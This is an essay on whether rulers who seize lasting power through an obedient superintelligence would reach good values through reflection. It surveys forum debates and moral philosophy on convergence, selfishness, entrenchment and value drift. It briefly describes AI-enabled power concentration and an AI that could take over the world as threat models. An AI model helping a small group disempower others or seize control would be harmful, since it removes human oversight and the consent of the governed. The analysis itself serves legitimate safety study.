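# Whether a small ruling group reflecting with AI advisors would converge on good values

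## What is being asked, and what would count as good values?

Advanced AI could let a few people take control of the whole world and keep it. The future would then depend on what those people valued and whether their values changed, since they might live for thousands of years with better advice than anyone has ever had. Some writers on AI think almost anyone in that position would eventually adopt good values. Others expect the rulers to stay selfish, or to protect their original beliefs from change. The dispute draws on moral philosophy, psychology and the record of past rulers, and a fair amount of it depends on what people mean by "good".

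### The scenario

Suppose that a head of state, or the leadership of an AI company, comes to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI more capable than any human at practically everything. The AI is intent-aligned, so it does what its controllers intend, whatever their values are. No rival has anything comparable. The rulers don't need soldiers who might mutiny or workers who might strike, and medicine or some other technology has stopped them from ageing. They face no realistic threat of losing power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the general danger as a small group using AI to disempower most people, in an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

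Power is not this concentrated today. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns even 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. People take the scenario seriously because AI could remove the constraints that have kept power spread out. Heads of state have always needed the public's labour, as well as generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might turn on them. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could do much of this work instead. Death has also ended many reigns, but values built into AI systems could outlast the ruler. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd says that developers will probably make the first very powerful AIs follow instructions rather than give them values of their own, and that one person or a small group is therefore fairly likely to end up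 in charge.

### Reflecting under better conditions

Everyone revises a value now and then, sometimes because they learn a new fact. Suppose a woman gives money every year to a children's home abroad, then learns that it takes children from living parents because full dormitories attract donors. She stops giving and now wants the children returned to their families. Noticing an inconsistency can also lead someone to revise a value. Suppose a father makes his daughter help with the housework because he believes everyone who lives in a house should help clean it, then realises he has never asked his son. He can make his son help too or excuse his daughter, and consistency alone doesn't tell him which to do.

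A person can revise general principles to fit judgments about particular cases, and revise those judgments to fit the principles. Philosophers call the state in which neither needs further change reflective equilibrium. Idealized reflection is thinking about one's values with more information, time and reasoning ability than people actually have. An idealization procedure is the set of rules for this reflection, such as which facts and arguments to consider, how long to continue and who may stop it. Rulers with nobody above them would choose their own procedure.

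The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and that it act where those wishes agree. How far the AI extrapolates matters a good deal. At what Yudkowsky called short distance, Fred would agree with his extrapolated wish as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need a long education first. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

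Writers now apply CEV to single dictators, which changes the idea. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people who had "grown up farther together", and warned against modelling the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. A lone ruler is closer to the person in the cell. A bigger difference is that an AI built for CEV acts on what people would want after reflection, whereas an intent-aligned AI acts on what its controller wants now, and runs the extrapolation only if the controller asks for it. The rulers in this scenario own something like the genie in Yudkowsky's example, which Fred orders to stop arguing and grant a dangerous wish. Yudkowsky thought that giving Fred such a genie would be close to shooting him.

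A different proposal, the long reflection, concerns a whole civilization. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that once humanity is safe from existential catastrophe, it should put off irreversible projects and spend a long time working out what is valuable. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects guesses at how long this would take, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps... a million years". Rulers who did not age could reflect for that long, but they would not have billions of other people to argue with.

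### Moral truth, and caring about it

If moral realists are right, the rulers would be looking for facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks. Anti-realists think there are no such facts. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that when a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can usually think instead of "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process".

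Idealizing subjectivism holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever that person would value after some idealization procedure. This works well for one person thinking about the future, but it is awkward when that person is a ruler. A ruler might reflect for ten thousand years, make no error of fact or logic, and still want above all to fill the galaxy with statues of himself. A realist can call him mistaken, but an idealizing subjectivist has to grant that the statues are valuable for him, even though everyone else may hate the result. So for an anti-realist, whether the rulers would reach "good values" has to mean whether they would reach values that other people would endorse on reflection.

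Finding the truth, if there is one, also wouldn't be enough, because the rulers would have to care about it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, draws on an old philosophical distinction between two ways of wanting the good. Alice fights racism and believes that this is the best thing she could do. If she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, she wants the good *de re*, meaning she wants only the particular thing. If she would switch, she wants the good *de dicto*, meaning she wants whatever is good, and so she has a motive to find out what that is. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most people today aren't motivated in this second way, and instead want more of the various things they like, including their own power.

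The essay calls the hopeful outcome "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence". Most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and this moves them to pursue it as such. In a world with five rulers, the "widespread" part is easy to satisfy because five people hold all the power. The hard part is for people from different starting points to reach correct moral views and feel moved to act on them. Forethought points out that if this were likely under good conditions, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing an excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't believe this, though a surprising number of people who read their drafts did.

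### Where the rulers could end up

The rulers might remain selfish instead of converging on good values. They may reflect at length, but only about how to get more for themselves, in which case it would make no difference if all their AI advisors agreed about what is good. Supporters of CEV have had to plan for this. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's idea, discusses a "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90% of humanity, even after any reasonable extrapolation, would approve of a world where they had rights themselves but could create and hurt artificial people. As a fallback, it suggests leaving out of the extrapolation whatever in people would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power, but with a small ruling group, that might leave nothing to extrapolate.

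Rulers might instead entrench their initial commitments, such as to a religion or a nation, and allow only reflection that can't unsettle those commitments. This differs from selfishness, since a zealot may sacrifice a great deal for the creed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to politicians picking advisors who share their outlook, then asking how to put it into practice. Herd thinks it unlikely that someone with secure power would give up the freedom to change his mind, but a commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) can easily imagine religious people doing so to make sure they never lose their faith.

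The remaining possibility is drift, where values keep changing without getting any better. Forethought describes reflection as partly a random walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, most people's values look alike today, but hardly anyone has reflected much, so this is poor evidence of how similar their values would be after a million years. The same commenter on *Many individual CEVs* worries that someone could make thousands of small changes to his own mind, each a sensible trade at the time, and end up a psychopath who is pleased with the result and might well call it moral progress.

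These can combine. One member of a ruling group may stay selfish while another drifts, and a ruler might drift for a century and then lock in whatever he has come to believe.

### Good by what standard?

In one possible future, one man keeps a few thousand galaxies for his private amusement and everyone else lives in health, peace and comfort. Writers on this subject would give different answers about whether that outcome is good, often without really disagreeing.

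The lowest bar is that the future should be better than an empty universe. Oliver Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) mainly argues that Putin's extrapolated values would meet this bar. Habryka disclaims moral realism and doesn't think that all minds converge as they get wiser, but claims that these values would be pretty good "compared to nothingness or inhuman values", such as those extrapolated from a random mammal or a current language model. One commenter applies the same standard and disagrees, putting the expected value of Putin controlling a superintelligence below that of human extinction, on the ground that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake.

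A higher bar is that the future should be good for nearly everyone alive in it. Herd comes close to this, counting an outcome as good if it has high total approval from those living in it and many thoughtful people today would also approve of it. By that measure, Herd gives 90–99% odds of a good or very good outcome from a single ruler with secure power, and 1–10% odds of a very bad one. However, total approval can be high even if a minority is miserable. Rulers with a superintelligence could also manufacture approval, so the definition relies heavily on its second condition to exclude such outcomes.

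MacAskill and Moorhouse set a much higher standard, a future close to the best achievable. *Better Futures* defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great one at least 50%. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of what it could be. A society like today's without its worst faults might still fall far short of that standard.

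The man with the private galaxies easily clears the first bar and probably clears the second. But if his world has a tenth of the value of the best feasible one, it falls far short of even "mostly great". Herd's 90–99% and MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about convergence can therefore both be right. A commenter on *How to make the future better* similarly objects that an AI-enabled dictator's values would very likely be worse than the ideal but not clearly worse than the average person's, and that the ideal seems the wrong comparison.

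Some of the conflict remains after this sorting. Herd also sees a substantial chance of near-optimal outcomes, in which rulers choose roughly what everyone would prefer. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even two people who both became utilitarians could disagree so much about which experiences are best that each would think the other's ideal world lacked most of the value.

### What the hopeful answer needs

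For rulers to get to good values by reflecting, and for this to change the future, five things have to go right:

1. The rulers want to reflect.
2. The procedure is open, so that it can reach conclusions they would now reject.
3. The advice they get is honest.
4. The reflection leads somewhere good.
5. The rulers act on it before they, or anyone else, have locked in something worse.

In the comments on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate between Herd and another writer, one reader questions the first condition, doubting that a ruler with endless entertainment available would ever get round to moral self-improvement. The reader suspects Herd of assuming a small, constant chance each day that the ruler will ask for it. On that assumption, a daily chance of one in 100,000 becomes about 97% over a thousand years. But the chance might not stay constant,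 because the ruler might first ask for some other change to his mind that leaves him never wanting to reflect. The same reader notices a gap between the third and fourth conditions, since an advisor could truthfully tell the ruler that he would feel happier and more fulfilled as a Confucian or a Scientologist.

High confidence is also hard to reach because all five conditions must hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. A 90% chance overall would require about 98% for each. The conditions support one another, since someone who wants to reflect will also tend to want honest advice. For the same reason, a ruler who fails the first condition will probably fail others.

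In the essay, Herd expects rulers to become better people over time, but says in the debate's comments that the argument doesn't need anyone's values to change. If a ruler cares about other people's wellbeing even slightly more than he wants them to suffer, he only has to tell his AI to make their lives better. That could be enough, without any reflection, to make the future good for nearly everyone alive. It would help far less with meeting the highest standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best futures are a narrow target, which a ruler is unlikely to hit without trying to find out what those futures are.

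## Why do some people expect even a dictator to end up with good values?

Some Forethought readers surprised MacAskill and Moorhouse by thinking that even a global dictator might bring about a mostly-great future. The 2026 essays that argue for optimism make a weaker claim. They start from the view that fear and need drive most of the rulers who do terrible things. On this view, a ruler with a superintelligence and no rivals would have little to fear and would need nothing from anybody.

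### Cruelty as the price of staying in power

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, from April 2026, Habryka disputes the prediction that Putin would still do terrible things with the world if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to defend his position, and could make himself as wise and well informed as he liked. Habryka thinks this prediction confuses what Putin's position requires with what he wants. The argument borrows from *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. A dictator depends on a small circle of supporters, so he has to buy them off, crush his rivals and keep everyone else too weak to revolt. A much kinder person would have to do much of this to stay in power. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. Putin probably does enjoy being admired, but his admirers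 don't have to suffer for that.

If Habryka is right, secure power would remove the reason for most of what Putin does now, and his other wishes would count for more. Putin has friends, almost certainly loves some people, wants Russia to prosper, and finds many of the same things beautiful as everyone else. Habryka guesses that the vast majority of people, including those with terrible records, would want a world full of happy people living recognisably human lives.

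One commenter imagined a more selfish dictator, who stores nearly all the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keeps only a small court, where everyone lives and dies at his whim. Cruelty would then be a large part of life in the universe. Habryka answered that most people want children, and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe.

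The same security would also remove a ruler's reasons to treat people well. A commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* points out that a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' labour doesn't need to keep them healthy or educated, so how he treats them depends on whether he cares about people at all. The commenter thinks Putin cares slightly about ethnic Russians, which might be enough to make them fantastically rich, but wouldn't say the same of every world leader.

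Habryka disputes the idea that only a monster becomes a dictator, arguing that the climb to power selects mainly for competence. Habryka puts Putin at about the 90th percentile for evil. Narrowing Russia's population of roughly 140 million to one person takes about 27 halvings, but narrowing it to the worst tenth takes only three or four. On Habryka's estimate, then, nearly all the selection was for other things, such as skill and luck. Habryka also distrusts the usual picture of foreign leaders, because people in almost every country think their own leaders are just and their enemies' leaders are evil.

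Another commenter rejects the halvings' assumption that evil and competence are separate traits. In this commenter's view, people reach the top by being good at stopping rivals from combining against them, and that skill can't be removed without changing the person. Stalin's paranoia, for example, kept him ahead of a palace coup. If such a man no longer needed to watch his subordinates, he might simply feel lost.

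A reader of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* defends part of Habryka's position with a comparison to baseball. Players have to run, but one who loves running and practises it at the expense of hitting and fielding won't get far. Similarly, a politician may have to hurt people on the way up, but one who enjoys it will waste effort on hurting people and get a bad reputation. The reader grants that sadists may still seek power. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that most rulers are sadists, but no reason to doubt that they are callous.

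Callous rulers could cause enormous suffering as a by-product of getting what they want, much as factory farming does. Habryka expects a superintelligence to find ways to satisfy the same wishes without the suffering. The ideal source of meat, for example, is muscle and fat grown on their own, without a cow that can feel. Even courtiers made only to admire the ruler might be unable to suffer once a superintelligence had perfected them for admiring. One reader objects that Habryka applies this reasoning only to bad wishes. If a ruler wouldn't care whether his admirers had inner lives, it is unclear why he would care whether the happy people in his utopia did, and he might fill the universe with beings that seem happy but feel nothing.

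In the comments, Habryka is more than 90% confident that the outcome under Putin in particular would be better than an empty universe, which is a low standard. Habryka wants to persuade people who would rather rush to build American AI than slow down and risk a Chinese one that serves Xi Jinping. An empty universe is the relevant comparison for them because rushing makes it more likely that nobody ends up in control.

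The argument also assumes that Putin has a largely aligned superintelligence and uses it to think. Habryka concedes that most worlds in which Putin took control would go "much dumber" than that. But Habryka thinks Putin understands the value of intelligence, so with a superintelligence and centuries to live, he would surely use it to improve himself and would have to make an effort to stay the same. A commenter replies that Putin could become far cleverer and better informed without ever examining his values, and might even lock them in, since that would be rational by his current values.

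### Whether safety makes people better

Seth Herd's essay of August 2026 also proposes how a ruler's values would improve. It assumes that most people wish others more good than harm, and that circumstances shape how people act and, over the years, their character. Hard competition makes people worse, and no ruler in history has been able to stop competing, because losing power could mean torture and death for him and his family. Herd concludes that it is the competition that corrupts rulers. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be the first to hold power without that danger, so his defensive habits should fade.

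He would also be the first dictator to know what was going on in his country. A Soviet regional party chief once assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks that bad information and bad management have killed far more people under dictatorships than malice has, and that a truthful superintelligence would end both. The ruler would also have to give up almost nothing to be kind.

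The last step is moral growth. The ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and since they couldn't hurt him, he would probably ask his AI whether they had a point. Herd thinks this is roughly how people grow, by hearing criticism when they are safe and have honest advice. After centuries of this, most rulers would settle on something like "libertarian utilitarianism", keeping a great deal for their own projects and otherwise wanting everyone to be free and well off. Herd thinks ordinary human drives lead to these values once a person makes those drives consistent, whether or not moral truths exist.

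This reasoning leads Herd to put the odds of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the odds of a very bad one at 1–10%. In a comment on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, Herd guesses that around 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are not under pressure, and that the figure might reach 10% among those who win power. So the estimate is largely a guess about how many powerful people are sadists. The two ranges add up to 100%, which leaves almost no room for a merely poor future. Yet Herd's list of dangers includes a basically decent ruler who never accepts that AIs can be conscious and keeps mistreating them forever.

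Some of Habryka's readers also think much anger and malice comes from not feeling safe. Others answer that this doesn't describe psychopaths, or that Stalin and the Kims became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared. Herd would say even those men could still lose everything. If so, no past ruler's behavior can confirm the theory.

### The debate with cousin_it

Herd developed the case by debating cousin_it, a user of the online forum LessWrong. Each wrote a statement in private and revised it in response to the other's. They still disagreed when they published, after about ten rounds in a month.

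cousin_it thinks that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them, and that little else about a ruler's situation matters. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with robot factories wouldn't need to take from anyone. cousin_it's next example is the early United States, which didn't need Native Americans' labour and treated them terribly anyway. But it did want their land, as Herd points out. In both cases the victims were weak and their rulers had something to gain, so neither case can separate the two explanations. That would take a ruler with complete power over people who had nothing he wanted.

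Some of cousin_it's points don't depend on history. A ruler with galaxies to spare might not give them to existing people, because he could create beings he liked better. If he did decide to help everyone, he might do it according to his ideology, for instance by giving gay people conversion therapy. Herd admits that the early years could be rough, but expects the ruler to drop strange or incoherent preferences once he has had the time and security to reflect.

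Herd and cousin_it still disagree, partly about whether anyone's power would be secure. Herd expects almost unlimited wealth, and says the two would agree without it, because leaders would then take most of what there was and leave little for everyone else. cousin_it answers that competition among rulers can use up any amount of wealth, and that the winners would be those who spent least on ordinary people. This objection applies to rival rulers and is weaker against one ruler or a united group. Neither writer wants a single ruler, but Herd defends the idea as less dangerous than giving everyone an AI that could take over the world.

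### Would the ruler ever get round to it?

The reader of the debate who doubted that an endlessly entertained ruler would bother with moral self-improvement thinks comfort tends to make people complacent. He or she argues that moral and intellectual progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings that people can't avoid, and that many turn to self-improvement only after failing to distract themselves. The reader imagines putting a three-year-old in charge. The child gets every wish, and faces challenges or matures mentally only if he asks to. He would be completely safe, but he probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself. An adult starts with more, including a conscience and some practice at arguing, but he too would have to ask for challenges and for help maturing.

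The same reader's other worry, that he might ask for something else first, amounts to a race. Suppose that on any given day there is a chance *e* that the ruler begins honest reflection, and a chance *d* that he does something that rules it out for good, such as telling his AI to make him permanently content with himself. Let *P* be the chance that reflection comes first. On the first day he either begins to reflect, or forecloses it, or does neither and faces the same odds the next day. So:

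*P* = *e* + (1 − *e* − *d*)*P*, which gives *P* = *e*/(*e* + *d*).

If, for illustration, a ruler's daily chance of beginning to reflect (*e*) is 1/10,000 and the daily chance of something foreclosing reflection (*d*) is 1/2,000, reflection comes first only one time in six. If nothing could foreclose it, the ruler would begin reflecting after about 27 years on average. With foreclosure possible, one of the two events happens after about four and a half years on average, so living for a million years would give him almost no better chance than living for fifty. Making both events ten times rarer wouldn't help either, because only the ratio matters. For reflection to come first 90% of the time, *e* would have to be nine times *d*.

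If foreclosure were a danger only in the first five years, reflection would come first about 45% of the time. Patience helps a ruler only if his mind is still open when that period ends.

*e* would be larger for a ruler who already wanted to do whatever is good, or who liked argument and kept critics around him. Boredom and curiosity might raise it over the centuries, and an advisor that pointed out his contradictions unprompted might raise it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that it would be small for most people today. Many would find open-ended reflection on the good senseless, assume that their views would survive it, or see their more reflective self as alien and unwelcome. For example, someone buying his partner a birthday present would probably still buy it even if he suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he could no longer justify favouring his partner over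 a stranger.

*d* would be large if the ruler could alter his own mind from the start, if he had a faith he was afraid of losing, or if he gave his AI permanent orders in the first weeks, while he still feared rivals. It would be smaller if he could undo changes. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, Herd describes a scheme in which the ruler tries out a change for a while, then returns to his earlier state and decides from the record whether to adopt it. Another commenter notes that these trials would have to be long to catch slow drift, though short ones would catch blunders. Letting the earlier self veto changes could also block real improvements, so a safeguard that lowers *d* might also lower *e*.

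### Knowledge first, or control over one's own mind?

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka from May 2026, argues that the result can depend on which power the ruler gets first. Its example is Hitler with godlike abilities. If he first gains a perfect understanding of economics and psychology, he learns that the Jews didn't cause what he blamed them for, and drops his anti-Semitism in embarrassment. But if he first gains the power to rewrite his own mind, he may realise that values can drift, dread becoming more like the people he hates, and make his Nazi ideals permanent. The reply also describes a problem with gaining knowledge first, though that order seems safer. Someone who knows everything but reasons badly can explain away what he knows, and correcting his reasoning already means changing how his mind works.

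One commenter rejects the distinction between learning and changing, because learning is a way of changing. For example, a person who hears that a restaurant has closed stops wanting to go there. On this view, Hitler's values haven't been properly extrapolated until he takes in that his hatred failed to get him what he wanted. That may be right about CEV as an ideal, but it doesn't help with an actual ruler, who can stop learning whenever he likes.

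The reply's author adds in the comments that reflection may have more than one stable endpoint. Most people dislike beer at first, and many come to enjoy it if they persist. Someone who dislikes it now and feels no social pressure to like it has no particular reason to persist. He would be glad afterwards if he acquired the taste and wouldn't miss it if he didn't, so both outcomes are stable under reflection. Caring about other people might be a similar acquired taste, and a ruler who lacks it may see no reason to acquire it.

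In the reply, the author also finds a gap in Habryka's reasoning. Even if Putin isn't exceptionally evil, that is reassuring only if ordinary people would use godlike power well. The author guesses that 5–50% of people would keep hurting others even when they had nothing left to gain from it, and that such people are more common among the powerful. A commenter guesses that fewer than 5% would want large-scale suffering, and thinks that revenge on a few enemies, though terrible for them, would leave most of the future intact. Herd's figures are also guesses.

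An estimate that counts only sadists would miss the reply's other category, the "CEV-insane", who would destroy what humans value without wishing to be cruel. One such ruler might believe that death gives life meaning and make everyone mortal again. Another might conclude that life is suffering and end all life, or damage his own mind while trying to improve it and remain in charge of the universe.

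## If there are moral truths, would a well-advised ruler find them and act on them?

Habryka and Herd base their optimism on ordinary human wishes, so their argument doesn't depend on there being moral truths. Moral realists think some things are good whatever anyone believes, which gives them a further reason for hope. If they are right, a cruel ruler and a kind one who ask what is good might both find the correct answer with enough time and good advice, much as two people adding up the same long column of figures should reach the same total. This would help other people only if the ruler's reasoning led him to the truth and learning it changed what he did.

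Moral realism also doesn't guarantee that every moral question has an objective answer. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that a realist need only claim that some moral truths are fully objective. There might be a fact about whether a ruler may torture prisoners but none about how he should share out the galaxies. In that case, even perfect reasoners could disagree about the galaxies.

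### Would perfect reasoners agree?

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the three main schools of moral philosophy agree far more than their followers think, and "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". Consequentialists judge by results. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally want everyone to follow, and contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. As Baumann (2018) explains in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, Parfit holds that everyone has reason to want whatever is best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reason decisively outweighs this one. He infers that the principles everyone could rationally want everyone to follow are the ones that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. A consequentialist who thinks in terms of rules would choose the same principles, and very likely nobody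 could reasonably reject them.

A selfish ruler would dispute the premise about impartial reasons and say that his own interests give him stronger reasons, a possibility that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Philosophers from all three schools have also complained that Parfit misdescribed their view. Baumann grants that the schools agree about which acts are right, but objects that they would still disagree about why. That disagreement would matter less to the ruler's subjects, who mainly need him to act rightly. They should worry more that a rule about making things go best gives a ruler little guidance until he knows which outcomes are best. Two utilitarians could both accept the rule and still disagree about what an ideal world would be like.

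Parfit's view also depended on people agreeing under ideal conditions. Chappell (2012) explains in *Knowing What Matters* that Parfit accepted that if many people still disagreed deeply in such conditions, it would be hard to believe that we alone could recognise the truth. Parfit blamed much of the present disagreement on ignorance of the facts, distorting influences and people using the same words for different ideas. He also thought non-religious ethics was too young to rule out eventual agreement. Superintelligent advisors would strengthen this hope. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our best philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If that's right, centuries of human failure to settle moral questions are weak evidence about what better minds could settle.

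In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made the bolder claim that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires, however different they were at the start. By his definition, a fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, deliberates correctly and has desires that fit together. Such agents could still have different tastes, because they could agree that each should have whichever ice cream he likes. Opposition to cruelty is harder to treat as a taste. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) borrows the example of someone who opposes cruelty unconditionally and wants not to be cruel even if he should come to want to be. Rational agents would therefore have to agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes, as well as on their ideals. If Smith is right, reasoning alone would have to change the mind of a ruler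 who regarded his cruelty as a taste like any other.

Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that it has helped to end disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel replies that the people who came to agree usually already shared a moral vocabulary and an upbringing, and that force, guile and religious authority produced much of the agreement. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of the facts and the logic.

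Smith (2024) gives up the original argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calling it "a failure". He explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are both excellent. Each considers the other's premises carefully, finds grounds for rejecting them and makes his own beliefs and desires coherent, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say that one of them isn't an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to say whose premises deserve belief, and he found no way to do that without already assuming what is desirable. A ruler's AI could give him every argument that either philosopher knows and still leave him to choose between their premises.

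Smith now starts from what it is to be an agent. Some agents are better at being agents than others, just as some parasites are better at living off a host. The best possible agent would do what he has reason to do in any situation he might face, but his later self or other people could get in his way. Smith concludes that all ideal agents would want everyone to be able to pursue their aims, and would want not to interfere with anyone.

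An agent could also get his way by being strong enough to dominate everybody else. Smith thinks this is too fragile, because the others would interfere whenever he was weaker. A ruler with secure power might answer that his own dominance is about as robust as anything could be. Even if Smith is right, his theory includes the wish to help everyone in what makes an agent ideal. The theory gives us grounds to criticise a ruler who lacks that wish, but no reason to expect him to acquire it by thinking.

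### Disagreement that might never go away

Opponents of moral realism have long cited disagreement as evidence against it. If moral inquiry led to the truth, they argue, careful inquirers should come to agree over time, as scientists often do. Yet many moral disputes look permanent. Either there are no moral truths or our methods don't lead us to them, and for a ruler's subjects the second possibility is about as bad as the first. The important disagreements are those that would persist under ideal conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls "radical".

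John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that psychologists had found some likely examples. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes two of them. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found that white Southerners in the United States were more likely than white Northerners to call violence in answer to an insult "extremely justified". They also tested employers with made-up job applicants. One applicant had been convicted of accidentally killing a man who had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, and another had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated them alike.

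The other study asked Chinese and American undergraduates about a town where a murder would set off deadly riots unless the authorities punished someone at once. The authorities didn't know who the murderer was, so they framed an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students that it was right. The two groups largely agreed on factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether riots would have caused suffering. Doris and Plakias thought it implausible that either group was irrational or biased, since nobody had anything at stake in an imaginary town.

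Fitzpatrick answers that most everyday moral judgments are quick intuitions that people have never examined. If so, the two studies don't show what people would believe after reflection. Fitzpatrick also notes that the Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they minded it. Both groups may have valued liberty and social peace and differed only over how to trade one against the other. This helps realism more than it helps people living under a ruler, because the ruler decides how to make such trade-offs and could frame an innocent man even if he regretted it.

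*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* defends realism differently, by arguing that there may be more than one sound morality. It treats honour as a system of rules for competing over prestige, which is radically different from liberal morality but plausible in some settings. If so, a ruler could reflect very well and still adopt a code of honour that his liberal subjects would hate.

Philosophers may be the best evidence of radical disagreement, since they have the training, know one another's arguments and have spent whole careers on the questions. Several leading philosophers wrote replies to Parfit's *On What Matters*, and some thought he was simply wrong. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volume III* describes how Parfit then tried to show that there was less disagreement between them than it seemed. Human philosophers still fall far short of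 ideal conditions, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any confident estimate of how much disagreement is radical seems premature, because nobody has settled which influences count as errors, such as whether emotion distorts moral judgment or helps it.

An honest AI could correct a ruler's factual mistakes and point out errors in his reasoning, but self-interest would be harder to correct. Moral realists often blame self-interest for moral disagreement, arguing that people resist views that condemn what they want to do. A ruler who controlled the world would have more to lose from accepting such a view than anyone before him, and more information wouldn't change that.

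Some realists don't think that truth requires agreement. Chappell imagines aliens who sincerely believe that pain is good and whose beliefs are perfectly consistent. If we and the aliens have all reasoned flawlessly from different starting points, there is no mistake in reasoning to look for, unlike when two thermometers disagree and each gives us some reason to suspect the other. On this view, we can know that pain is bad because we started from roughly the right place, however many others didn't. According to *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters (2018)*, Parfit replied only that the mere possibility of such disagreement is a much weaker challenge than actual disagreement.

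Chappell's defence may well save realism, but it removes the reason for expecting rulers to converge. A ruler who started with the wrong moral beliefs, like the perfectly coherent Caligula that philosophers sometimes imagine, could remove every inconsistency from his beliefs and still be monstrous. How much this matters in practice depends on how many real people are like that. Most rulers presumably already believe that at least their own pain is bad.

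### Knowing the truth and not caring

Suppose the ruler does find the truth. Internalists think that moral beliefs motivate by their nature, so anyone who really believes stealing is wrong will be more averse to stealing, other things being equal. Externalists think that someone can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no more averse to it than before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that neither externalism nor internalism should make us confident that the ruler would find moral truths and act on them. If externalism is true, he might know what he ought to do and not care. Plenty of people believe they should give to charity and still don't. If internalism is true, he has a motive to avoid finding out what he ought to do, because knowing would make him want to act against his own interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people are reluctant to sit through a lecture on their duty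 to give for a similar reason.

Smith offers realists a partial answer to the externalist. Someone who believes that helping others is desirable but has no desire to help is incoherent, and people who reflect try to become coherent. As argument changes their beliefs about what is desirable, their desires should change too. But a ruler could restore coherence just as well by talking himself out of the belief, and he might prefer to because everything he owns is at stake.

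Smith also describes a crude form of self-control, in which a man pinches himself whenever he doesn't want to do what he believes he has most reason to do, until the pain makes him want to do it. A ruler could have his AI give him the missing desire directly. But he would first have to want that desire, and an externalist sees no guarantee that he would.

### Can a ruler avoid a truth he doesn't know?

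The internalist half of the dilemma raises a puzzle, because the ruler seems to need some idea of a particular truth in order to avoid it. Without that, he might read about an ancient famine to pass an evening and come away convinced that he owes his subjects a great deal. People can avoid the charity lecture because they already have a fair idea of what the lecturer will say. Similarly, a ruler who suspects that an honest inquiry would oblige him to give up his power knows enough to avoid the inquiry, even if he couldn't state any of its conclusions.

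A ruler who thinks he is good has no such suspicion. He expects the moral truth to agree with him, so he may well ask his AI what it is. If internalism is true, learning it would give him a motive to act on it that he never meant to acquire. Such confidence may keep people from reflecting, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect. But a confident ruler who does reflect won't be on guard against what he might learn, so the dilemma is probably weakest for rulers who are sure they are right.

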